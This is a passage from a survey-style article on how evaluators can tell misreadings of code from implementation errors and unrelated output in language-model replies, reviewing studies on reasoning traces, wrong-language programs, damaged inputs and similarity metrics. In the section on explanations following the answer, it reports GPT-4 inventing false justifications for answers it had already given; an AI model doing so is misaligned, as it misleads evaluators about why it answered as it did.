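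Rong and colleagues then used program analysis to find the parts of the code that connect the input to the output, and increased the model's attention weights on those parts while it wrote its reply. Accuracy on the renamed programs where the model had scored 40.20% rose to 78.30%, slightly above its score on the originals. They hadn't retrained the model, so it evidently could already answer but had failed to use the relevant code. This result is stronger evidence about the cause of the errors than a drop in accuracy alone. But the change in attention also produced longer reasoning, so part of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

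The idea that models answer from a program's apparent intent is older. *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 530 multiple-choice questions from three Python courses. GPT-4 correctly answered 90.7% of the questions without code and 81.0% of those with code. The paper suggests that models probably capture what code is meant to do better than what it formally does, because they learn from code alongside people's discussions of it. That would explain a misreading of `keep_evens`, whose condition does the opposite of what its name suggests.

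This remains a hypothesis, since Savelka and colleagues acknowledge that the questions with code may simply have been harder. They also examined the 67 questions with code that GPT-4 got wrong and sorted the likely reasons into five categories, including faults in the questions themselves. One question asked which line would load a file into a DataFrame, a kind of table. GPT-4 chose a line that only loaded the file, and rejected the expected line because it also assigned the table to a variable. Savelka and colleagues considered that answer defensible, so calling it a misreading would be harsh.

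### Misreadings and slips in reasoning traces

A written reasoning trace often shows whether a model misread the code or made a slip while working through it. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* examines traces from four 2025 models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model predicted the results of 427 Python programs, with 12 inputs per program, and was right roughly 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, the benchmark and the kind of input. Annotators sorted the failures into nine categories. The table below gives the total counts across the four models for valid inputs, and its third column uses the labels defined earlier.

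| Category | Failures | Usual label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Implementation error | Counts 100 list elements as 96 |
| Indexing | 127 | Mixed | Thinks a loop runs when its range is empty |
| Misreported output | 116 | Implementation error | Works out "aaayyyaba" but reports "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | Implementation error | Omits updates inside a loop |
| Lack of verification | 99 | Implementation error | Doesn't check whether 2639 is prime |
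| Input misread | 97 | Misinterpretation | Gets the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | Mixed | Judges two different characters equal |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Mixed | Misunderstands how `split()` divides a string |
| Hallucination | 34 | Mixed | Claims that a working program exceeds its time limit |

Errors in the mixed categories have to be classified case by case. In one indexing error, Claude took `range(-11, 0, -1)` to produce the numbers from −11 up to −1. The step of −1 makes Python count down, and since −11 is already below 0, the range is empty. Claude was wrong about what the code means, so this is a misinterpretation. In another indexing error, Gemini treated two neighbouring elements of a list as the same, which looks more like a slip. The hallucination category is also mixed. Claiming that a program times out when it doesn't is a misreading, while inventing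 large numbers after correctly stating the rule for computing them is an implementation error.

Input misreads alone make up about 7% of the 1,400 failures. If every failure in the mixed categories were also a misreading, the share would be about 29%. So in most failures, these models probably read these programs correctly and made a mistake afterwards. This estimate assumes that the categories marked as implementation errors contain no misreadings, which nobody has checked.

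A follow-up experiment supports this view of the computation errors. The researchers took 439 of them, computed the miscalculated step with a line of Python, and gave the model the correct value along with its earlier reasoning. Only 181 remained wrong. The corrected cases look like slips, because the model needed only the right value to reach the right answer. In the rest, some models failed to use the value properly or had also made a mistake in a loop or branch.

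Skipped statements are more direct evidence of lost state than the correlation in Le and colleagues' study, because the trace shows the missing update. If a loop should add 5 to a total and the model skips that line, it carries the old total forward even if it understands the program. Lost state can therefore cause an implementation error as well as a misreading. But a trace is useful for diagnosis only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

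### Explanations that follow the answer

In an early study, Lehtinen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer 399 multiple-choice questions about 60 short programs that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-3.5 got 122 wrong and GPT-4 got 47 wrong. The researchers labeled the mistakes with ten error codes, and almost every type was less common with GPT-4. Illogical descriptions of execution fell from 31 to 10, and miscounted line numbers from 30 to 13. GPT-3.5 misunderstood a code element in six cases, for example by calling Python's built-in function `sum` a variable, while GPT-4 made no mistakes of this type.

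The exception was hallucination to justify an incorrect answer, which rose from 3 cases to 14. In one example, GPT-4 had to identify the last line of a loop in a program that averages the positive numbers in a list. It chose line 6, but the correct answer was line 7. In its explanation, it correctly placed both lines inside the loop, then claimed that the loop ended on line 6. This is a misinterpretation, but the explanation became false only when GPT-4 had to justify the answer it had already given.

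Lehtinen and colleagues attribute the rise to the order of GPT-4's replies. GPT-4 almost always gave an answer first and then an explanation, whereas GPT-3.5 mixed the two. GPT-4's explanations therefore defended whatever answer it had already given. A small informal trial suggested that asking the model to explain each option before answering might help. The evidence for this cause is weak, and both models are long out of date. Still, when a false explanation follows a wrong answer, an evaluator can't assume that it shows why the answer was wrong.

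The remaining codes cover other errors in replies that stay on topic. GPT-3.5 gave a valid explanation and then a contradictory answer 9 times, offered no explanation 8 times, and gave an answer that wasn't among the options 5 times. In 12 cases, GPT-3.5 answered a somewhat different question from the one asked, and GPT-4 did so in 6. About half of these cases involved the role of a variable, where the choices were open to interpretation.

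The labels were uncertain. In a practice round on 54 mistakes, the two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.501, which is only moderate agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion before labelling the rest.

### One wrong interpretation, repeated

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that a model that doesn't understand a task often interprets it the same way each time. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B to write ten programs for each task. They called it "detrimental semantic collapse" when all ten behaved identically on the test inputs and none was correct.

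One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and strings. Claude consistently returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal. The hidden tests required the largest integer, but the task description doesn't include this requirement.

With the original task descriptions, this kind of collapse affected about 3% of tasks in HumanEval, 10% to 16% in MBPP (another set of short Python tasks), and 18% to 32% in LiveCodeBench (a set of contest problems). When the MBPP descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the rate rose to between 23% and 55%, up to 5.5 times the original rate. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) gives an example of the same general problem, in which unclear versions of an MBPP task led to worse or incorrect code.

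These figures don't measure how often models misread the task. Claude's interpretation of "maximum value" fits the written description at least as well as the one in the tests, so it doesn't contradict the task, as a reply must to count as a misinterpretation. No program can satisfy every requirement of a contradictory description. On LiveCodeBench, the model may understand the problem but choose the same bad algorithm ten times. Richter and Papadakis attribute the high rate there partly to the difficulty of the problems, and making the descriptions less clear hardly changed it.

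The study shows that agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence that it understood the task, which matters for methods that measure variation across repeated samples. In a simulated conversation, GPT-4.1-mini asked a clarifying question only when its own programs disagreed. Asking questions raised its success rate on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, but on 23% of the tasks it gave a wrong program without asking a question.

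Models may converge because they fill gaps in the description with the most familiar interpretation, much as they can rely on a familiar function name instead of the code to judge what a program does. Richter and Papadakis measured how often models converge but didn't test this explanation. They note that the HumanEval and LiveCodeBench descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which can make up for missing details. Claude's success rate on a single attempt fell by 5.0 points on the unclear HumanEval tasks, compared with 35.7 points on the ambiguous MBPP tasks. The two sets also contain different tasks and different rewritings, so the examples may not account for the whole difference.

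### When misreading is rare

Clear requirements can make misreading uncommon even when the programming is hard. For *Idea First, Code Later*, an expert competitive programmer reviewed 22 solution write-ups by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for 11 problems from one contest. The expert found that 21 of them described the task with no crucial details wrong or missing.

The exception was a problem about chains of slides between buttons, which DeepSeek-R1 clearly misinterpreted. It assumed that each button must have equal numbers of chosen slides arriving and leaving. The problem has no such requirement, and adding it ruled out valid solutions.

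Most of the errors came after comprehension, in the algorithm or the code. Seven of the 22 write-ups had an inadequate algorithm: five wouldn't solve the full problem and two were too slow. None of the seven led to a passing program. The other 15 had a correct algorithm and led to 12 accepted programs, two that ran too slowly and one that crashed. An evaluator who saw only the programs would find 10 failures and might blame many of them on poor comprehension.

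One of the five wrong algorithms may come from misreading the problem. In a problem about arranging students, DeepSeek-R1 treated a restricted shift as free movement. The expert recorded this as an error in the algorithm, but if the problem states the restriction, ignoring it is also a misreading. The count of one misreading in 22 therefore depends on how the rubric defines a misreading.

The sample is also too small to give a precise rate. Even if the write-ups were independent, one case in 22 would fit a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 23%. The expert rated every problem as easy or medium to understand, and contest organisers try to state every rule and limit. Colleagues usually leave more unstated when they request code, so misunderstandings may be more common in everyday programming.

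## When do models produce output unrelated to the program?

Models produce unrelated output when the program has little or no influence on the reply. A model that calls `keep_evens` a filter for even numbers is still using the program, even if it relies only on the function's name. The model may be too weak for the task, a habit from training may outweigh the instructions, or the program may be damaged before it reaches the model. Much of the evidence is indirect, because researchers more often count outputs that don't parse or are in the wrong programming language than outputs that have nothing to do with the program.

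### Models too weak for the task

Fang, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, removed the comments from programs in C, JavaScript and Python and gave them to five models with the instruction "Analyze the code and tell me what it does." The programs ranged from a few lines to more than 10,000. Four graduate students checked GPT-4's explanations by hand and judged 97.4% of them correct. In one misinterpretation, GPT-4 said that a stock-market program used pandas, a data-analysis library that the program never imports.

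Three small open models, LLaMA-2-13B, Code-LLaMA-2-13B-Instruct and StarChat-Beta, tended to write several short, inconsistent statements instead of an explanation. LLaMA-2-13B also repeated the question, wrote hints to itself, and in many cases changed the question, for instance by adding a request to find vulnerabilities. On long programs, all three models tended to return part of the code, or a rewritten version of it, without explaining it. When Fang and colleagues obfuscated the JavaScript programs, rewriting them to be hard to read without changing what they do, the three models usually just returned part of the code.

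A repeated question is degenerate text. The added request about vulnerabilities is less serious, because a reply to it would still be about the program. Copied code is harder to classify, but it fits best under degenerate text, as a fragment. For example, if a model answers a request to explain `f` with `return [x for x in xs`, every token comes from `f`, but the reply contains no claim about it.

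Fang and colleagues don't report how often each behaviour occurred. Their accuracy scores don't show this either, because they removed the copied code from the small models' replies by hand before scoring them. They conclude that these models could not do code analysis, but there are other possible causes. LLaMA-2-13B is a foundation model, trained mainly to continue text, and a natural way to continue a question is with more questions. Some programs were also probably too long for the small models to take in at once. All five models are now long out of date.

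A stronger model may decline a task that a weaker one attempts. Fang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for readable versions of 100 winning entries from a contest for obscure C programs. GPT-3.5 wrote code for all 100, but only about 20 compiled and 8 worked. GPT-4 wrote code for 76, of which 19 compiled and 4 worked. In other cases it replied that the program was obfuscated and would take an expert a lot of work to decipher. GPT-3.5 produced slightly more working programs, but about a quarter of GPT-4's replies should be classed as "no answer". The compile rate doesn't show whether GPT-3.5's broken programs were related to the originals.

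Scores on a judging task are just as hard to interpret. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) built CodeJudge-Eval, a benchmark in which a model reads a programming problem and a proposed solution, then chooses a verdict from a list. The benchmark contains 1,860 solutions, and its easiest version has three options: correct, fails to compile, or some other error. The grading software searches each reply for the chosen option and records a failure to answer if it finds none. A model that ignored the request and wrote its own solution could therefore get the same mark as one that returned nothing.

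Six of the eight small open models scored below random guessing (33.76%) on the easiest version. A score below chance could come from unrelated output that contains no verdict, or from a model giving a fixed answer. A model that always answers "correct" would score 9.57%, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct scored 9.62%, so it may have answered "correct" almost every time. Only the replies could show which of these happened.

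### Programs in the wrong language

Stronger models can also ignore an instruction, such as which programming language to use. In *Programming Language Confusion*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on about 75,000 program samples in 16 languages. In their opening example, a version of CodeLlama-13B replied in Python to a prompt that asked for a Java function to find the last two digits of a factorial and supplied the function's first line in Java.

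Moumoula and colleagues measured how often this happens by combining several programming-language detectors, which together identified the language correctly in 98.2% of a test sample. They also checked whether each program was valid in the detected language. The table shows the percentage of programs in the wrong language for five of the ten models. BabelCode is a collection of tasks in 13 programming languages. HumanEval-XL has instructions in 23 human languages, which explicitly name the required programming language. The last column covers translation from one programming language to another.

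| Model | BabelCode | HumanEval-XL | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 25.7% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 5.9% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.4% | 0.02% | 0.6% |

Moumoula and colleagues attribute the lower rates on HumanEval-XL to the explicit language keywords. This is plausible, but the two collections also contain different tasks. The human language of the instructions made little difference.

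When models wrote in the wrong programming language on BabelCode, five of them used Python most often, four used Java and one used JavaScript. Moumoula and colleagues call Python the "universal attractor", which slightly overstates their results. Models also switched between languages with similar syntax, for example from TypeScript to JavaScript. Between 92.5% and 99% of the wrong-language programs were valid in the language the model had used.

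The programs were generally not answers to some other task either. Depending on the language, 39% to 76% of StarCoder2's programs passed at least one test when it used the right language, and 21% to 63% when it used the wrong one. A program for another task might occasionally pass one test by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain rates this high.

Quantisation, which stores a model's internal numbers with less precision so it can run on smaller machines, often made the problem worse. StarCoder2's rate of wrong-language programs rose from 25.7% to 48.1% on BabelCode and from 6.9% to 31.1% on HumanEval-XL. Moumoula and colleagues say that quantisation increases confusion across all tasks, but the rates on translation tasks barely changed, and they fell for two of the four quantised models. On a set of tasks that named no language, Mistral-7B wrote Python 66.7% of the time at full precision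 and 99.9% of the time when quantised. Lower precision seems an odd reason for that change, and something else in the set-up may also have changed, because the quantised models came from a different software package, Ollama.

### Unrelated output or a format failure?

The Python reply to the Java request is related to the task, since it defines a function that computes a factorial and returns the last two digits. Some of its mistakes are also specific to the task. For example, one test case expects 4 for the factorial of 10, which is 3,628,800 and ends in 00.

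A Python program is still a failure if the request said Java. As in the earlier odd-numbers task, the label depends on whether the model misread the request. A reply that opens with "Here is the Java function" and continues in Python contains an implementation error, while one that opens with "You asked for Python" is a misinterpretation. The evaluator can record the wrong language as a format failure alongside the label, then run the program as Python to check whether its content is right.

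A planning experiment shows how easily an evaluator can get this wrong. *AlgoPilot* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 446 planning problems, with three attempts at each, for a total of 1,338 runs. The grading software expected answers in PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. A PDDL answer consists of a domain file, which lists the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes, and a problem file, which gives the objects, the starting situation and the goal. A separate program, the planner, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

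Qwen3-Coder, an 80-billion-parameter model, failed 1,312 runs when asked to solve the problems directly. In 941 of these, the domain or problem specification was missing, in 856 cases because the model had written Python. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to write code, which overrides format instructions for less common languages.

But the instructions in that experiment allowed Python, so the 856 replies didn't break them. They told the model how to format Python if it wrote code, PDDL if it chose automated planning, and a plain answer otherwise. The replies show a preference for Python and a mismatch between the prompt and the grading software. The software would have failed even a Python program that searched for a valid plan. Calling such a program "unrelated output" would be wrong, and even "format failure" would be unfair.

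Hao and colleagues also tested the model after telling it what kind of problem it faced and giving it the prompt for that kind. Their planning prompt includes PDDL templates and forbids Python. Qwen3-Coder's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 28.6%, so the permissive prompt caused some of the failures. Most runs still failed, and a preference for Python can't explain all of those failures. In the original experiment, 371 of the failed runs had supplied both files, but the planner could find no plan.

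Grading software can also make a sensible reply look like nonsense. On a set of word and logic problems, GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, scored 55.4% when told to answer directly and only 29.6% when told to choose a method first. The second prompt led it to put its answer inside a block of Python in 71.2% of runs. The grading software didn't run the Python. It extracted the text after "FINAL_ANSWER=", which gave results like `{difference}`, a variable name in braces, instead of the variable's value. An evaluator who saw only these extracted answers would probably take them for degenerate text. GLM-5 scored 83.9% when it replied in plain text and 5.5% when it used a code block.

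### Vectors in place of words

In the cases so far, the model received the program or request intact, but its input can also be damaged. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an unusual source of damage, in a system where several copies of a model work on a task together and pass each other their internal states instead of written messages.

Ordinarily, a model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, by looking it up in an input table. It processes the vectors and arrives at another vector, the hidden state. It then compares the hidden state with an output table to choose the next token, and the cycle repeats. The system that Yang and colleagues studied skips the choice of a token:

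1. The first copy, called the planner, reads the task and its own instructions and computes a hidden state h.
2. The system multiplies h by a realignment matrix W, which is meant to convert it into something like an input vector.
3. It rescales the result to the average length of an ordinary input vector. In symbols, the new input is r = a · hW / ‖hW‖, where a is that average length.
4. The model processes r as if it were the next token and produces a new hidden state. The system repeats this for 20 steps.
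5. Two more copies, a critic and a refiner, do the same, each with the earlier prompts and vectors in its context.
6. A final copy reads everything that has accumulated and writes the answer in ordinary text.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran the same system without the vectors, so the final copy saw only the task and the other copies' instructions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B's programs on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which add more thorough tests to two familiar sets of Python tasks. An output is invalid if the software could extract no code from it or if the code had a syntax error. An execution failure is a program that crashed, ran too long or gave a wrong result.

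| Tasks | Condition | Invalid | Execution failure | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (378) | Without vectors | 35 | 62 | 281 |
| MBPP+ (378) | With vectors | 207 | 71 | 100 |
| HumanEval+ (164) | Without vectors | 16 | 14 | 134 |
| HumanEval+ (164) | With vectors | 105 | 10 | 49 |

The vectors increased the number of invalid outputs about sixfold and hardly changed the number of execution failures. But the share of valid MBPP+ programs that failed rose from 18% (62 of 343) without the vectors to 42% (71 of 171) with them, which suggests that the vectors impaired the model's understanding as well as its ability to write code. The tasks that still led to valid programs may have differed in difficulty, but if anything they were probably the easier ones.

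The number of invalid outputs also doesn't measure how often the output was unrelated, because invalid outputs could include gibberish, English prose with no code, or a good program with one bracket missing. A valid program for some other task would count as an execution failure instead. Results on other benchmarks suggest that the model could still stay on task to some extent. With the vectors in place, Qwen3-8B solved 92.27% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 92.04% without them. Yang and colleagues suggest that code suffers more because it has to run, while the other tasks need only a final answer.

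Yang and colleagues then traced the damage to the realignment matrix. Qwen3-8B has separate input and output tables, and the matrix converts poorly between them. Its relative error was 0.919, where 0 is perfect and a matrix of zeros would score 1. When they left the matrix out and passed on the rescaled hidden states directly, accuracy on MBPP+ rose from 26.46% to 75.13%. Vectors of zeros gave 76.72%, and random noise of the same length gave 74.07%. The harm to this model therefore came from the particular vectors the matrix produced, not from the extra inputs or their lack of meaning.

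That result doesn't hold for Qwen3-4B, which uses one table for both purposes and so has an almost perfect matrix. Its invalid outputs on MBPP+ rose less, from 32 to 91, but random noise cut its accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 97.18% to about 25%.

The best evidence of a complete breakdown comes from the larger Qwen3-14B after 80 steps per copy instead of 20. It scored 5.56% on the same science questions and 0.67% on medical ones. Both sets are multiple-choice, so random guessing would score far higher. Most of the model's replies probably contained no usable answer, perhaps because they were gibberish or hit the length limit. It passed 3.97% of the tasks on MBPP+.

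### Programs as blurred images

Some models accept images, and a small enough picture of a program can use fewer tokens than its text. *Seeing Is Coding* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven such models understand code presented as images.

The software draws the program as black text on a white page of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels, then reduces the resolution. At 1× compression, the image takes up as many tokens as the text, and at 8× an eighth as many. The model cuts the image into small square patches, for example 14 pixels on each side, and an encoder turns each patch into a vector. Another component merges neighbouring patches, for instance four into one, and the model processes the resulting vectors together with those of the written instruction. At 8×, one vector has to represent many small, blurred characters.

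To find out what the models lose, Shi and colleagues asked them to copy out 100 Python files of 50 to 120 lines. The files came from repositories created after August 2025, too recent for the models to have learned them in training. They sorted the differences between the copy and the original into three levels:

- A token error is any token that differs, such as a 0 in place of an O.
- A line error is a line in which at least half the tokens differ.
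- A block error is a run of three or more line errors.

Most models made token errors even at 1×. At 8×, line errors rose sharply for most of them, and block errors became dominant for the weaker ones. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a change from copying the code in the image to hallucinating code that isn't there. Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro made few block errors even at 8×.

A token error is a literal misreading. An invented block is unrelated output because nothing in the image corresponds to it, though the rest of the reply may be a faithful copy. But a block error, as defined, isn't necessarily invented. If the comparison pairs lines by position, one skipped line misaligns every later line and produces a long run of errors in an otherwise perfect copy. For each kind of error, the published rates also count files with at least one such error, so a file with three bad lines counts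 the same as one the model made up entirely.

Another of their experiments shows a kind of unrelated output that is much harder to notice. Models answered 200 multiple-choice questions about Python code in four conditions: with the code as text, as an image at 1×, as an image at 8×, and with no code.

| Model | Text | Image, 1× | Image, 8× | No code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6v | 78.5% | 72.6% | 39.7% | 37.2% |
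| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% | 77.5% | 51.6% | 46.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 74.8% | 77.2% | 79.5% | 46.8% |

At 8×, GLM-4.6v scored barely higher than it did without the code. Its answers addressed the questions, and many were correct, but they hardly depended on the program. This shows up only in comparison with the no-code condition, because each answer read alone looks like an ordinary right or wrong choice. Gemini-3-Pro did not have this problem, and it scored slightly higher with the blurred images than with text.

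Giving a model a damaged program can be worse than giving it none. When models had to complete a line of Python with related code as context, Qwen-3-VL's completions were 49.7% similar to the correct line with the context as text, 45.0% with no context, and 35.5% with the context as an image at 1×. Similarity rose to 41.1% at 8×, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the blurrier image may have interfered less.

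### How common is it in strong models?

None of these experiments measured how often a strong model produces unrelated output when given a legible program and clear instructions. The closest figures measure different things. GPT-4.1-Mini, the newest model that Moumoula and colleagues tested, used the wrong language in 5.9% of its BabelCode programs, but most of those were probably attempts at the right task. GLM-5 left out part of the PDDL specification in 218 of its 1,338 direct planning runs (16%), but the prompt didn't require PDDL.

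Unrelated output is a kind of failure, so a model's failure rate is an upper limit on how often it produces unrelated output. The students accepted 97.4% of GPT-4's explanations in 2023, so at most 2.6% of the explanations were unrelated to the program. When told to answer directly, GLM-5 solved 91.6% of the ordinary coding problems in Hao and colleagues' collection, so at most 8.4% of its answers were unrelated.

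Classifying failures by type lowers the upper bound on unrelated output further. Only 2.4% of the 1,400 failures in the four 2025 models' reasoning traces were classified as hallucinations, the category most likely to include text unrelated to the program, and the published examples from that category are about the program. The expert review of 22 contest write-ups found none that were unrelated to their problems, though a sample that small is consistent with a true rate as high as about 15%.

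Unrelated output therefore seems to be rare in strong models when the input is clean, though these figures come from models that newer ones have since overtaken. The figures are of little use for predicting what happens with damaged input, where models differ widely, as GLM-4.6v and Gemini-3-Pro do. An evaluator who needs a figure for a particular model can read a random sample of its failures. If none of 100 sampled failures is unrelated to its task, the true share of unrelated output among that model's failures is probably below 4%.

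## How can rules, tests and text similarity separate the two?

Reading 100 failures by hand is manageable, but a benchmark run can produce thousands. Ordinary software can sort many of them before a person or a judge reads any. An evaluator should first check the form of the reply, which takes the least compute, then execute any code, then compare prose with a reference description. Sampling the model many times on the same task takes the most compute and should come last. These methods reliably find missing answers and often find unrelated text, but they are much worse at identifying misreadings.

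### Rules for the form of a reply

An empty reply is easy to detect, and services that run models usually report whether a reply ended by itself or hit the length limit. A Python parser finds syntax errors and can also flag a function that contains only `pass`. For prose, counting repeated phrases catches most loops. This count is also useful for truncated replies, since some are loops that hit the limit.

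Rahmani (2026) found in *Debugging Code World Models* that a limit on output length can badly distort an error rate. A code world model learns to simulate a program by writing out each line it executes and the values of the variables. Rahmani gave one such model about 8,000 tokens per task. On CruxEval-O, a set of short output-prediction tasks, it got 14.2% wrong and ran out of tokens on another 0.8%. On HumanEval, also used for output prediction, the figures were 4.5% and 4.1%. Truncation therefore accounts for about 5% of the failures on CruxEval-O and nearly half of those on HumanEval. Rahmani attributes the truncated runs, which count as "no answer", to the number of tokens needed to write out every step, often of a long loop, and not to mistakes in executing the program.

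Software can also catch some misreadings in these traces by checking that every line the model claims to execute appears in the program. An invented line is a misreading, while a correct line followed by wrong values is an implementation error. In a test with long sequences of variable swaps, Rahmani's model often wrote a swap that wasn't the next one in the program, which made every later value wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and the model predicted only the values, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. Without that help, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. The check only works on replies that quote the program.

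Rules about the answer's format need more care. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* gave models a program in a small C-like language along with the language's formal rules. The models had to say whether the program would run or halt with an error and, if it would halt, which rule it broke. The study separates malformed output from three other errors: false success (calling a faulty program valid), false error (calling a valid program faulty) and wrong rule. On the human-written programs, the three strongest models each made between 661 and 1,028 wrong predictions out of 5,832. Each model's total included 509 to 779 false successes and 63 to 169 predictions that cited the wrong rule.

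Software can assign all four labels, but they don't correspond exactly to misreading. One five-line program set a variable to 0 and then computed a remainder with it as the divisor. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified the error but cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23, so the grading software marked it wrong. That is an implementation error, and a check that compares only rule numbers can't distinguish it from a real misreading. False successes are more likely to be misreadings, but a verdict of "success" with no explanation could also be a guess.

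### What a failed test leaves out

Suppose the task is to keep the odd numbers in a list, and three models submit a function that keeps the even numbers, a function that sorts the list, and a bare `pass`. Here is what each returns on three tests:

| Input | Expected | Keeps the evens | Sorts | `pass` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` | `[]` | `[]` | `[]` | `None` |
| `[1, 3, 5]` | `[1, 3, 5]` | `[]` | `[1, 3, 5]` | `None` |
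| `[1, 2, 3, 5]` | `[1, 3, 5]` | `[2]` | `[1, 2, 3, 5]` | `None` |

All three fail the task, so a pass/fail result doesn't separate them. Counting the passed tests is more misleading, because the unrelated sorting function passes two and the misreading passes only one.

Checking whether a program runs at all is even less informative. Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, altered the specification of a digital-signature format in 1,500 ways, for instance by removing a field or reversing a constraint. They asked GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, for a script that would generate messages in each altered format. Of the scripts, 99.8% ran but only 17.5% followed the specification. The rest failed in several ways:

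| Script | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the change but miscalculates the padding | 26.8% | Implementation error |
| Drops part of a self-contradictory specification | 29.3% | Often no fault |
| Drops part of a consistent specification | 18.0% | Mixed |
| Produces random strings | 7.1% | Degenerate text |
| Produces the standard, unaltered format | 1.1% | Misinterpretation |

Kozyreva and Hoque count all of these as hallucinations, which seems harsh. They prompted the model to ignore constraints it couldn't satisfy, so it may have been following instructions when it wrote many of the scripts in the largest group. They also asked for fallback output, which might explain some of the random strings.

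They suggest adding a simple checker that verifies a message's structure and whether its length fields match its contents. Because the format is so strict, the checker could pick out the random strings without a judge. To catch the scripts that ignored the change, it would have to check against the altered specification, because their messages are well formed under the standard one.

Stronger models also write programs that run but solve the wrong problem. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026), 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runnable simulations and 59% of GPT-5.4's had a confirmed mismatch with the physical problem in the request.

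An evaluator can learn more by running each failed program against the tests for the benchmark's other tasks. If the sorting function passes every test for a sorting task, that is good evidence that the model answered a different question. But the even-number filter would pass the tests for a task that asks for even numbers, even though it is a misreading of the original task, so the evaluator also has to check how closely the two tasks are related. The evaluator may also need to rename functions or reorder arguments before the other tests will run, and a program for a task outside the benchmark won't match any of its tasks.

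The closest published experiment is by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. They changed one piece of logic in the reference solution to each task and generated a new description to match. A model that relies on the familiar version may still write the old solution. Their index of this failure is

HMI = S × max(0, 1 − A_new / A_old)

where S is the average similarity between the model's code for the new tasks and the old solutions, and A_old and A_new are its accuracies on the two sets. A model with a similarity of 0.6 whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% would score 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

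Similarity to the old solution is weak evidence that a model solved the old task, because a correct solution to the new task also resembles it. Larger Qwen-2.5 models often wrote code that was as close to the old solutions as smaller models' code, or closer, yet on MBPP+ the index fell from 0.072 for the smallest general-purpose model to 0 for the largest. Running the old tests on the new answers would show directly whether a model had solved the old task. Since the two tasks differ by one piece of logic, an answer that solved the old task would be a misinterpretation rather than unrelated output.

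### Cosine similarity

Prose can't run, so an evaluator needs another way to compare an explanation with a reference description of the program. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with related content generally get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v align:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), that gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

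Two unrelated texts rarely have an embedding similarity of 0. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a piece of generated code scored 0.00 on execution but between 0.44 and 0.64 on embedding similarity, depending on the embedding model. Code that scored 1.00 on execution had similarities of 0.92 to 0.95. A similarity of 0.6 therefore means little unless the evaluator knows what unrelated texts score with the same embedding model.

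In an early study, *On Training a Neural Network to Explain Binaries*, Interrante-Grant, Davis and colleagues (2024) used embeddings to assess explanations in bulk. They used GPT-3, now long obsolete, to summarise compiled programs from their assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. Each program also had a human description. If the summaries reflected the programs, two programs with similar descriptions should have had similar summaries. For many pairs of programs, the researchers measured the embedding distance between the two summaries and between the two descriptions. The correlation between these distances was 0.056, barely above zero.

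That number doesn't show how the summaries failed, so the researchers read them. Most often, GPT-3 had confidently described a different program, which is unrelated output. For a function that counts the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1, it described a calculation of Fibonacci numbers. Other summaries were too generic to be useful, and most of these also count as unrelated output. One of them mentions a real instruction from the program, but it is a security instruction that appears in a great many compiled programs. A few summaries merely repeated part of the assembly code, which is degenerate text.

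### A baseline from shuffled pairs

To validate their method, Interrante-Grant and colleagues applied it to US congressional bills and their summaries, then replaced a growing share of the summaries with those of other bills. A comparison between two bills is informative only if both have kept their own summaries. When 20% of the bills have the wrong summary, both summaries are correct in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comparisons, so the correlation should fall to roughly 64% of its original value. The last column applies the same calculation to the other rows.

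| Bills with the wrong summary | Measured correlation | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| 20% | 0.487 | 0.463 |
| 40% | 0.326 | 0.260 |
| 60% | 0.180 | 0.116 |
| 80% | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| 100% | −0.014 | 0 |

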